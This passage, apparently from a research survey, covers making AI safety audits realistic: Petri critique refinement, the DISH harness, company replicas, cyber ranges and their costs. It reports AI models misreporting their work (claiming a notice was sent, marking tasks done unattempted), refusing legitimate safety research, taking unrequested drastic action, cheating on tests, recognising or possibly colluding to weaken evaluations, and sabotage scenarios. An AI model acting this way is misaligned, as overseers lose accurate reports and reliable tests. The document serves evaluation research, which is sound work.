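In the branching audits, the most concerning branch scored higher for concerning behaviour than the ordinary or refined audit on all three models. Some of that advantage comes from picking the worst of several attempts, which would raise the score even if every branch were equally likely to go wrong. Later branches also diverged from the seed. When the team excluded those that had diverged substantially, the score for Sonnet 4.6 was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for critique refinement and 0.23 for an ordinary audit.

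A branching audit cost $24.9 for Sonnet 4.6, $43.9 for Opus 4.8 and $30.4 for GPT-5.5. These amounts are 59% to 81% of the measured cost of refinement, but 1.1 to 1.3 times its corrected cost. By the corrected figures, branching audits were less realistic than audits with refinement despite costing more.

The paper concludes that longer, branching audits are the better use of compute for an evaluator who wants to find as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models seldom appear to game their tests. It recommends critique refinement when gaming is a concern and the evaluator needs confidence that a test reflects the model's real behaviour. This advice is sensible, but it depends on knowing how often models game tests, which is hard to learn from tests they recognise. The experiment also leaves out a simpler use of the compute, which is to run about 20 ordinary audits, each on a different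 seed.

### Audits that drift, and different misbehaviour

As with the rewritten scheming tests, making an audit more realistic can remove what it was meant to test. A judge scored how faithfully each audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 in ordinary audits to 0.73 in refined ones, and the scores for the other three models fell by less.

To find the cause, the team took ten seeds that were prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the seed's specific goal in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its advice more often steered the auditor towards ordinary conversation. The software already contained safeguards against this, including a reminder halfway through the audit to run the test.

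The gains in realism remained when the team kept only the seeds where adherence had held up, so drift does not explain them. But drift reduces the number of useful tests. In two of the GPT-5.5 audits that the researchers read, the model did routine work until the turns ran out. An evaluator who counted those audits as passed tests would claim a tighter bound on the failure rate than the evidence supports.

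Scores for concerning behaviour also changed, rising for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but falling for GPT-5.5. Refinement had changed the audits in much the same way for each model, making requests less blunt and the build-up slower, but the models reacted differently.

In one seed, the model is the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt is explicit about this, and every model refused. In the refined version, the prompt reads like one for normal shop software, and the user writes like a customer worried about scams. Sonnet 4.6 then searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, but objected to its own conduct one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

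GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had requested. As the monitoring system of a power station, it found falsified emissions reports and alerted the regulator. It complied when a director ordered it to stop, but sent a second alert when another false report was about to go out. The refined audit had no such emergency and included a manager GPT-5.5 could contact, and the model raised one alert through the approved channel. The number of GPT-5.5 transcripts that scored high for unrequested initiative fell from 13 in the ordinary audits to 5 in the refined ones.

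Opus 4.8's new failures came mostly from the length of the refined audits. In one audit, it told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The ordinary audit of the same seed was too short for this kind of false report to occur.

These shifts make the effect of realism hard to isolate. Sonnet 4.6 may have behaved worse because it was less suspicious, or because a polite, gradual request is more persuasive than a blunt one. A fall in misbehaviour, like GPT-5.5's, is ambiguous in the same way. A refined audit is partly a different test, so it can't fully replace the original. An evaluator who cares about drastic action in an emergency would still need the cruder version, or a scenario with a believable emergency.

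### The price of measuring realism

Generating audits for all the experiments in the paper cost about $101,000, only about half of the project's main costs. Measuring the audits' realism cost about $92,000, and further scoring by judge models brought the total to roughly $200,000, the price of 130,000 to 250,000 ordinary audits. Pilot runs and discarded versions of critique refinement cost another $32,000. Most of these figures ignore caching discounts, so they are upper limits on what the team paid.

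Measuring realism is expensive because the standard procedure compares each audit with 40 real transcripts. In the main experiment, producing 1,787 audits cost $27,100 and comparing them cost $17,900, or about $10 per audit. An ordinary audit costs about a dollar to run, so measuring its realism can cost several times as much as running it. One especially thorough check compared every simulated session with 50 real ones and cost $12,800.

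Evaluators who adopt the method could measure a sample of audits, rather than every one, when they change the auditor, the seeds or the model under test. The researchers halved the number of comparisons when they had to score every branch of the long audits.

### A test shaped by the model it tests

Almost every result here depends on judge models, but the team checked only the awareness scores against a researcher's ratings. The average of the two awareness judges had a correlation of 0.80 with those ratings. An older model, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of only 0.16 when it scored every behaviour in one call, as Petri's judge normally does. The scores for concerning behaviour and seed adherence, and the win rates, had no comparable check. Even the awareness check covered only transcripts that some judge had already flagged.

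Another difficulty is that copies of the model under test criticise the auditor's drafts and choose between them, and another copy judges the finished audit's realism. Refinement might therefore make audits seem more realistic to that model without making them more realistic in general. The team checked this on coding audits by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. Refinement still improved the judged realism, although by a different amount.

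Collusion would be more serious. A model that wanted to pass could favour drafts with a subtle giveaway, or advise the auditor to drop the difficult part. The researchers saw no sign of such reasoning but did not test for it. They expect to be able to detect collusion in current and near-future models. A model can also weaken its own test unintentionally. GPT-5.5's critiques led audits away from their purpose, and Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to advise on high-stakes moves, which probably made those audits less realistic. Using a different model as the critic would reduce the risk, but that critic might miss what the model under test finds suspicious.

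Refining only the few turns that matter most, or stopping once a draft is realistic enough, may reduce the compute needed. The paper suggests both methods but doesn't test either.

More refinement may also fail to close a gap that comes from simulation itself. The team started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were genuine and usually harmless. They then compared each audit with the original session. Four refinements per turn raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, but neither refinement alone nor running the model inside its real harness brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a 20% win rate.

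Recorded work can supply some of the missing realism. Lim and Neo gave an auditor the first part of a real coding session and let it continue for at most three exchanges. The continued sessions won 42% of their comparisons, almost matching the 43% for the original sessions. This win rate can't be compared directly with those above, but it suggests an auditor can continue a real setting for a few exchanges more convincingly than it can invent one.

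## Testing coding agents inside their real software

Evaluators of coding agents can reuse much of what they would otherwise have to invent. A commercial coding assistant already has a system prompt, a set of tools and a fixed way of passing information to the model, and public repositories contain plenty of code with real bugs. The threat models also justify the effort. In 2025 Anthropic described nine ways its models might contribute to catastrophic harm through sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues judge that six of them, such as planting backdoors in code, depend on the kind of access a coding agent has.

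### Real materials for the auditor

The simplest approach is to leave Petri unchanged and give its auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Kissane and colleagues put these in a directory and wrote an index that matches each item to the audits it suits. When setting up a scenario, the auditor browses the directory and copies or adapts what it needs.

The team's main experiment used five debugging scenarios and ran ten audits of each. In these scenarios, the code contains a real bug, but the failing test also includes a condition that no correct fix can satisfy. The user asks the model to leave the tests alone, so the model can either report the problem or cheat by editing the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the auditor, the model under test and the judge. In this experiment, the library raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

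With the library in use, the judge flagged transcripts as too clean much less often and users as unrealistic less often, which suggests that the gain came from these improvements. It flagged tool results that contradicted each other slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than one it made up.

The approach mainly requires someone's time to collect the materials. When the team supplied codebases less relevant to the scenario, realism fell only slightly, but the auditor more often ignored the library and invented a project. The approach did not carry over to chat, where giving the auditor real users' messages as examples made little difference in tests for flattery.

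### An imitation of the product

An auditor with a library still chooses which prompt and tools the model gets, and it can choose badly. Souly and colleagues removed that choice by building their imitation of Claude Code into the test software. The imitation copies Claude Code's tools, the pattern of its requests, and how it manages a long conversation.

Sonnet 4.5 rated the imitation as less like a test than ordinary Petri in 74% of comparisons on scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research. On ordinary jobs, models could hardly tell the imitation from real sessions. The drawback is that engineers have to revise the imitation whenever the vendor changes the product, and build another one for every other product they want to test.

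### The product itself

Ahlqvist and colleagues avoid that work by running the model inside the actual product. Their tool is called DISH, for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness (SWE means software engineering). It works with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes the open-source version as a collaboration with AISI's red team.

In the audits described in Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the product starts up in a sandbox with its own system prompt and tools, and the auditor writes to it as a user would. When the model calls a tool to read a file, for example, DISH intercepts the call and passes it to the auditor, which makes up the result. Only a few harmless tools, such as the to-do list, actually run. The product also adds notes to the conversation about the date, the operating system and the current folder. These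 notes describe the sandbox and could contradict the scenario, so DISH finds them and has the auditor rewrite them before the model sees them.

As in ordinary Petri, destructive commands do no damage, but the auditor still has to simulate the contents of every file and the output of every command.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each, 24 in all. In one scenario, a model competing for a contract finds that it can read and alter its rivals' files. In another, the model finds an editable script that will shut it down in ten minutes and destroy its work. The judge made the usual comparison with 40 real transcripts and also compared DISH audits directly with ordinary ones.

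| Model under test | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, DISH | DISH preferred to ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 69% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. In direct comparisons, every model found DISH audits more realistic than ordinary ones, but four of the five still identified the DISH audit about 97% of the time when it was paired with a real transcript. This is probably because the scenarios are high-stakes, and a genuine system prompt doesn't make a shutdown script more plausible. Gemini 3.5 Flash's small gain disappeared when the researchers cut the product's own text from the transcripts, so the rest of the audit had not become more convincing.

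Critique refinement reduced how often models voiced suspicion, but DISH did not. Using both gave the highest win rate on every model, although for GPT-5.5 that was only 9%.

Generating all the audits for the DISH experiments cost about $10,000 and judging their realism cost about $33,000, but neither figure is a good guide to what an evaluator would pay to use the tool. The main set of 720 audits cost $7.50 each to generate, but a third of them used critique refinement, which makes every turn more expensive. A follow-up of 400 short audits comparing DISH with ordinary Petri cost about $2 each. Most of the judging cost came from checks that put existing audits through further rounds of comparison. An evaluator who accepts the published evidence can skip these checks and run a model inside its real product for roughly the price of an ordinary audit.

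### Recreating real coding sessions

The task alone is enough to identify a high-stakes scenario as a test, so these scenarios reveal little about how convincing the environment is. To isolate the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues held the task fixed, adapting the method that Souly and colleagues had used with their imitation. They used the audits mentioned earlier, which start from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions that research fellows had with Claude Code. They cut off each session and its re-creation before the user's second message. A judge then compared each re-creation with its original in both orders, which gave 100 judgments for each method and model.

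Compared with ordinary Petri, DISH raised the win rate by 6 to 16 percentage points on three of four Claude models, but not on the fourth, Opus 4.7. Neither DISH nor critique refinement brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, and combining the two methods did not reliably help.

Both transcripts in these comparisons start from the same ordinary request, so the judge can't rely on an implausible task to tell them apart. Under DISH, the system prompt and tool definitions are also real. The main remaining difference is that a computer produced one set of tool results and a language model made up the other. A win rate below 20% therefore means the judge can usually detect the simulated environment.

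Some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves. The same 50 sessions served as the reference for all four models, so most models were compared with a session that a different model had carried out. A judge could notice differences in how the two models write or work. The gap is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much the invented tool results help a judge tell the sessions apart.

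The result looks worse than the near-chance detection Souly and colleagues reported for their imitation. Newer judges are probably better at detecting imitations, and setting each re-creation beside its own original makes differences easier to spot. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, DISH won 29% of the time on Opus 4.8, while ordinary Petri won 14%. On Sonnet 4.6, DISH won less often than ordinary Petri, at 26% compared with 31%.

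The benefit also depends on which model plays the auditor. With Opus 4.7 as the model under test, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 16% when GPT-5.4 was the auditor, but lowered it from 22% to 13% when Opus 4.7 audited itself. Averaged over five combinations of auditor and wording, DISH had a slightly lower win rate against the real sessions than ordinary Petri (13.6% versus 15.8%), yet judges preferred DISH in 59% of direct comparisons. Win rates therefore do not rank tests on a single scale of realism, and a small change in win rate does not show that a test has improved.

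### What happened to measured misbehaviour

In May 2026 David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar published Gram, a framework like Petri for auditing Gemini agents. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. If models hide misconduct when they suspect a test, more realistic tests should instead have revealed more of it.

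AISI's study of sabotage in safety research also found none. Souly and colleagues cast each model as a research assistant inside an AI company and varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model being changed was the assistant itself, and whether a user was present. Some purposes were meant to provoke resistance, such as making models less inclined to protect themselves, while others were routine, such as improving a model's mathematics.

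An LLM judge flagged a small share of four models' runs as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the flagged runs, and all the ones they read were false alarms. In most of these, the model had done the work less well than it could have but had given a reasonable justification.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, mostly because they objected to the purpose of the research. Whether the research would change the assistant itself made no overall difference to how often they refused. In runs without a user, both models often reported a task as finished without attempting it, and in some runs they began the work after two or three automatic reminders. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help AISI staff with their own research in real use, so the refusals, at least, were not only a product of the tests.

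Even unprompted, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. AISI has since improved its imitation for a further study of research sabotage, but Ahlqvist and colleagues report that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of those audits.

*Gram* and the AISI study leave two explanations open. Crude tests may overstate misconduct, by pushing models into it or by mislabelling innocent behaviour. Or realistic tests may give models fewer occasions to misbehave.

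### Overstated misconduct or fewer occasions

The best evidence for overstatement comes from *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, which tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would sabotage safety-related code. Krakovna mentored the project, so it is not fully independent of *Gram*. The paper compared ordinary Petri, which received a short idea for each scenario, with a version that received a detailed blueprint. To produce a blueprint, one model writes a short story about how sabotage might happen in a particular workplace, and another checks it for plausibility. The first model then turns the story into a list of files, a system prompt, tools and instructions for the auditor, which usually include not nudging the model being tested.

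Each version ran 16 scenarios five times, and neither found clear sabotage in its 80 audits. When ordinary Petri flagged a run, it was often because the auditor had nudged the model towards sabotage. The blueprint version flagged fewer runs, and these more often reflected the model's own choices. Some of those choices went beyond what the model had permission to do, though sabotage did not explain them well. Counting ordinary Petri's flags without reading the transcripts would therefore have overstated the model's misconduct.

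The blueprints also make repeated runs comparable. An ordinary auditor invents a new workplace every time, so its five repeats are more like five different tests on one topic. With a blueprint, the files stay nearly the same, and an evaluator can estimate how often the model misbehaves in that situation. The drawback is less variety. By the rule of three, 80 independent audits without sabotage would imply a sabotage rate below about 4%. If the five runs of each scenario tend to have the same result, there are effectively only 16 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 17%.

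Neither *Gram* nor the blueprint study shows that realism by itself reduces misbehaviour, because both also removed nudges. Two other experiments come closer to changing only the realism. In Kissane and colleagues' impossible test, Sonnet 4.5's cheating did not change significantly, while the older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the more realistic audits, with a wide margin of error. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the same 24 scenarios when they added DISH. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly on most models, and from 0.31 to 0.41 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell slightly on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

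If crude environments made models misbehave, both experiments should have shown a clear fall in misbehavior. The results suggest that the near-zero rates elsewhere are due more to the missing nudges than to the more realistic environments. But the DISH comparison is imperfect, because running the real product also changes how much pressure the auditor can apply. One of the 12 original scenarios, like its reworded version, calls for a system prompt that tells the model it must succeed at all costs. Under DISH, the auditor can't write the system prompt, so it has to apply that pressure another way or leave it out.

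The product can also affect behaviour directly, whether or not the model suspects a test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding jobs in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without comment in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, and in all six in OpenCode, another coding harness. With so few replies, the difference could be chance. If it is real, a test outside the product would give the wrong rate.

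How much occasion a test should offer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The rate of misconduct in real use is roughly

share of sessions with an occasion × rate of misconduct when there is one.

Suppose a model commits sabotage in 5% of sessions where someone pressures it to, and such pressure occurs in one real session in a thousand. The rate of sabotage in real use is then one in 20,000 sessions. A test that always applies pressure will measure 5%, while a few hundred realistic tests without pressure will almost certainly find no sabotage. Both results are accurate, but the 5% figure greatly overstates how often sabotage happens in real use, and finding none without pressure doesn't show that the model resists pressure.

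By this standard, the first explanation is right about crude audits whose flags nobody checks, and about pressure that real users would never apply. The second is right about the remaining pressure, because some real managers push for shortcuts. The second also applies to the AISI study in a different way, since a model that openly refuses a task can't secretly sabotage it. A high refusal rate leaves fewer runs in which sabotage was possible, and the evaluator should count only those runs when calculating an upper limit on the sabotage rate.

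An evaluator could separate the two effects by running each scenario with and without nudges, in both a crude and a realistic environment. At about $2 an audit, running 50 scenarios ten times in each of these four versions would cost roughly $4,000 before grading and human review.

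## Building copies of websites and company systems

A coding agent can run inside its real product because its work stays in files that a sandbox can hold. An agent that does office work reads other people's messages, changes shared records and writes to colleagues, so evaluators can't test it in a real company. They can have a model make up the result of each action, as Petri and DISH do, but invented results probably help the agent recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators can instead build a *replica*, a working copy of a website or company system filled with invented data. The replica runs real software, so a file that the agent saves is still there an hour later.

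### What a replica contains

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, includes a task that uses nearly every part of the replica. The agent has to manage a sprint, a fixed period of planned work, for a database project. It finds the unfinished jobs in the project tracker, moves them to the next sprint and messages the people responsible. It then downloads the project's code, runs a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and uploads a summary to a shared drive. A project manager comments on the summary, and the agent has to revise it.

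The task needs four working applications and an account for the agent on each. The tracker needs a history of jobs that fits the code and the staff list, since a firm with three tickets and no old messages would look fake. The colleagues have to answer when the agent writes to them. After the run, a grader has to inspect the files, messages and records to see what the agent did. The whole system then has to be reset to a known state so that one run's changes don't affect the next.

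Engineers can install and connect the applications and write the code that resets the environment and grades the results. People who know the trade have to supply the tasks and plausible data, and define what counts as a good result. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the same division of labour at commercial suppliers, where software engineers build the environment and hired doctors, lawyers or accountants describe the work and write the expected answers.

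One of TheAgentCompany's finance tasks shows why both engineers and domain experts are necessary. The agent fills in a US tax form from the company's books and has to ask the finance director two ambiguous questions. An engineer can check that the boxes contain the right numbers, but only someone with financial experience would know which questions are ambiguous. A safety test needs that person even more, for instance to judge whether changing the date on an invoice is a correction or fraud.

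### What the market charges

Much of the public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a 2026 post published by the research group Epoch AI.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace chat service | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
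| Exclusive use | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Some of these figures come from very few sources. The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, and the $300,000 figure comes from one interviewee. Two founders of supply companies independently gave the multiple for exclusive use. Several interviewees agreed on the range for tasks.

Most of these products are for training. An employee at one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant.

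A safety evaluator can reuse a training environment's applications, accounts, data and reset mechanism, but its tasks are less suitable. Training needs tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a buyer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A safety evaluator usually wants the ordinary part of the job to be easy, so that the model reliably reaches the point where it could misbehave. Buyers of training tasks also insist on graders that a model can't trick, while a safety evaluator may leave a loophole open to see whether the model uses it.

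The grader needs changing too, because it normally checks only whether the agent did the job, not what else it did. *OSGuard* (2026) converts tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark of desktop work, by altering the starting state and adding checks. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The converted version adds entries from other sites, and the agent passes only if it deletes the YouTube entries and keeps the rest. Converting a task this way costs far less than building a new environment, but it mainly suits damage that a program can detect afterwards.

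Suppliers argue that buyers should pay more per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a model will soon attempt each training task 64 times per training run, writing 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that is $480 a run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. They conclude that buying cheap tasks would waste the computing spent on them. The three work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, but their reasoning is sound, though limited.

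Evaluators run safety tests less often, which supports a lower price for them. Ten runs on each of ten models at $4 a run cost $400. But a faulty safety test also wastes reviewers' time and may hide a real problem.

### The simulated company

We can estimate what TheAgentCompany cost to build because Xu and colleagues published the labour involved. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months to produce 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task including the shared environment. Assuming their time is worth $50 to $100 an hour, the benchmark cost $150,000 to $300,000, or roughly $860 to $1,700 per task.

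TheAgentCompany kept costs down by using open-source products instead of building copies. GitLab holds the simulated company's code, ownCloud its files, Plane its project tracker and RocketChat its messages. RocketChat does much the same job as Slack, so a free download replaced a Slack copy that might have cost $300,000. Some of the data came from real software projects, and team members wrote the rest.

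For *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) catalogued about 16,600 workplace applications and judged that only about 3,400 could run free of charge in a sandbox. The others needed a paid licence, an online account or special hardware, or had no screen interface. An evaluator can substitute a similar product, but the agent is then not tested in the software its real users have.

Running the simulated company is cheap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the paper's later results, took an average of 27 steps and $4.20 per task, so one pass through all 175 tasks costs about $735. The simulated colleagues add almost nothing to the cost, at most 2.4 cents per exchange. Each is a language model given a short profile with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In an early version, the team examined all 41 tasks that involved colleagues and found one faulty conversation, which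 they traced to an ambiguous role description.

Agents can also do things in working software that its builders did not plan for. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to match. Xu and colleagues were measuring capability and report this as a curious mistake, but a safety evaluator would want to know how often it happens.

The simulated company is openly artificial. It is called The Agent Company, the name appears in its internal web addresses, and its staff list describes the first employee as an agent "being tested". A safety evaluator would first have to remove these signs. Changing the names is easy, but disguising the benchmark is harder because its files have been public since 2024.

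Other researchers have since built on the company. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses its services to test agents that have very large sets of tools. For *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark from three of the company's four applications. They wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o vary the people and circumstances to make 356, and checked every one. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

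An LLM judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks that reached the risky moment, depending on the model. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting warning is that, according to the judge, 35% to 49% of tasks never reached the risky moment, often because the agent could not log in or find its way around a website.

This left Claude Sonnet 4 with about 215 usable tasks out of 356, a loss of 39.7%. Each usable test therefore cost two-thirds more to build than if all 356 had been usable. If none of the 215 had shown unsafe behaviour, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1.4%, compared with 0.8% for all 356.

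The judge was unreliable. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human raters classified 21% as early failures and 72% as unsafe, while the judge classified 42% as early failures and 36% as unsafe. It mistook recoverable errors for the end of the task and missed harm that the agent caused without mentioning it.

The original graders had faults too. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company* adapts the benchmark for a public library of AI tests, and the first stage covers 10 of the 175 tasks. Its developers found that many of the original graders reject correct answers over small formatting differences or penalise a model for omitting something the task never requested. These faults remained even though Xu and colleagues had reviewed the code for every task and manually checked the whole benchmark at the end. Buyers should therefore expect to pay for repairs after delivery, which the market prices above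 do not show.

### Spreading the cost over several models

Let *E* be the price of the environment, *T* the number of tasks, *c* the price of each task, and *R* the number of model releases on which the evaluator can use them. Then

build cost per task and release = (*E*/*T* + *c*)/*R*.

Suppose an evaluator buys a $300,000 replica and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. The bill is $600,000, or $2,000 per task before any model has run. Reuse reduces this quickly:

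| Releases tested before the replica loses its value | Build cost per task and release | Build cost per run, with ten runs of each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 3 | $667 | $67 |
| 10 | $200 | $20 |

Even after ten releases, the build cost per run is about five times the $4 it costs to run a task in TheAgentCompany. Adding tasks also lowers the build cost per task, but only the environment's share of it. With 50 tasks instead of 300, each task would cost $7,000 before the first run, and with 3,000 tasks each would cost $1,100.

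The replica may lose its value early if it leaks into training data. If this happens after the third release and the evaluator buys a complete replacement for the remaining seven, the total cost doubles to $1.2 million, or $400 per task per release. If only the tasks have leaked, the evaluator can keep the replica and buy 300 new tasks, for a total of $300 per task per release. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to store the software, data and tasks separately, so that they can replace each one alone.

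Those calculations hold only if the evaluator notices the leak. Leaks are likely where safety and training teams share environments. Kourabi and Patel report that buyers keep the records of earlier runs and feed them into later training. A safety team that borrows its employer's training replicas is testing the model in an environment it was trained in. An outside evaluator who buys a non-exclusive copy has a similar problem, since the developer may have bought the same one.

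Exclusive use reduces this risk but costs four to five times as much. If $600,000 is the non-exclusive price, exclusive use would cost $2.4 million to $3 million. It lowers the cost per release only if the replica stays useful for more than four to five times as many releases as a non-exclusive one. An exclusive contract also doesn't stop the buyer's own staff from training on the replica.

An evaluator can avoid the supplier's markup by building the replica in-house and keeping it private. Xu and colleagues instead released their code, data and environment. The release made the later safety benchmark possible and let others find the faulty graders, but it also gave any developer collecting training data access to the tasks.

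### Generating replicas automatically

These costs change if a model can build the replica. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) describes a system that generates working fictional websites in a median of 20 minutes, for about $1.93 each in model calls. *Weblica* (2026) produced more than 2,800 such sites. Because they run locally, they reset and respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds per action on the live web.

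Imitating a particular site is harder, because the builder can't see the code and databases behind it. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to explore the site in a browser, record its layout, its images and what each click does, and then build a local copy. A second agent, which can't edit the copy, tests it and compares it with the recorded evidence. The first agent then repairs any errors in the copy and returns to the original site if the evidence is incomplete.

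The method has produced copies of 244 sites. For the 84 with cost records, model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, with a median of $1.60. These figures are a lower bound because they leave out some model calls and all other computing costs. Of 85 attempts in one group, 59 produced copies that passed the checks, 15 were blocked by the source site, 6 failed, and 5 produced no report. The recorded cost comes to about $3.74 per copy that passed, less than 1/5,000 of the market price.

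Part of that gap comes from differences in quality. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means letting a model write the software without checking the result closely.

Other projects support this complaint, at least for first drafts. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a coding agent built six applications, including an email service and a calendar. The first versions typically had buttons that did nothing and inconsistent records, and they improved only after several rounds of human review. Aggarwal and colleagues found that unaided agents stopped early, used placeholder data, left programs on the wrong screen and reported success without checking.

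Their remedy resembles the one in *WebAnything*. The agent that sets up an application has to produce evidence, such as screenshots and logs, and a second agent inspects that evidence. They prepared 200 real applications this way, and they say that preparing one by hand can take experts weeks. When the inspector was a different model, it found about two more problems per environment, mostly small ones. In a medical laboratory system, for instance, a model checking its own work accepted the patient records as realistic. A different model read the script and found that the records were made up, although comments in the code attributed them to public health agencies.

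Tasks also turn out better when a more expensive agent writes a few examples first. Aggarwal and colleagues had a capable agent write five tasks for each application while using it, and a cheaper model then expanded these to about 75. In a trial on ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks written from such examples started in the right state, compared with 55.2% of those written without them.

Automatic graders were harder to get right. Scripts that a model had written to check the final state matched human judgments on only 43.3% of 60 runs. A model that used a checklist and had access to the correct answers matched them on 93.3%.

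Even after careful checking, the features of a generated copy still work less well than those of a copy that people helped to build. Xie and colleagues compared their automatic copies of five sites with versions from WebHarbor, a project in which people work alongside coding agents. Human raters judged the automatic copies closer to the original on 12 of 14 pages and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies passed only 19 of 30 tests of whether features worked, while WebHarbor's passed 23. In a comparison with the automated system from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), Xie and colleagues' copies passed 29 of 33 tests and the other system's passed 21.

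A builder's own checks do not reliably catch such faults. In the 229 cases where both the builder and the independent tester reported on a site, the builder's checks had passed in 219, and the tester found discrepancies in 39. One copy was still loading images from outside, which also breached its isolation.

Bugs can distort the results of safety tests. A dead button can stop the agent before it reaches the opportunity to misbehave, and an agent that works around a fault may look as if it is breaking rules. Placeholder data can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The usual quality measures hardly address this last problem, because matching pixels and working buttons do not show whether a model would believe a site is real. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that researchers know how to check whether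 a generated environment is correct but have done much less work on its fidelity, diversity and complexity.

Developers already train agents in copies like these. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-use agent whose developers built sites with a method based on *WebAnything*. Models trained on many generated sites may learn to recognise the generator's recurring patterns, even on a site they have never seen.

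Cheap copies can still get around the leak problem, because an evaluator can build a new one for every release and discard it afterwards. Human checking then becomes the main expense. Assuming that checking each copy takes an engineer one day and costs $800, a copy costs about one twenty-fifth of the $20,000 market price. That price dates from January 2026 and may have fallen as coding models have improved.

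Copying a real site can also infringe copyright or violate the site's terms of use, and Xie and colleagues advise builders to copy sites only with permission. Copying is less useful for a company's internal systems. A browser can record how a page looks and responds, but a convincing simulated company also needs years of consistent messages, invoices and staff changes, and someone who knows the business has to judge whether these are believable.

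## Cyber ranges and tests with live internet access

A *cyber range* is a replica of a computer network that evaluators build for an agent to attack. The agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Evaluators use ranges to measure whether a model could carry out a serious attack, but the long and often frustrating runs have also produced some of the clearest known cases of misbehaviour.

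The simpler alternative is a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent looks for a hidden piece of text and may need to exploit only one weakness. A real intruder has to get into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and repeat this until it reaches something valuable. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would score 95% on separate tests of those steps, but it would complete a 20-step attack only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if a single failure ended the attempt. Separate tests also don't measure how agents backtrack and try again. AISI therefore built two ranges with long attack sequences and tested seven models on them. It later tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of its ranges from start to finish.

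A cyber range needs a working route to the goal, in addition to the engineers and data that any replica needs, and checking that route by hand takes time. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges. At an assumed $100 an hour, one human run would cost about $2,000.

### How the cost grows with the token budget

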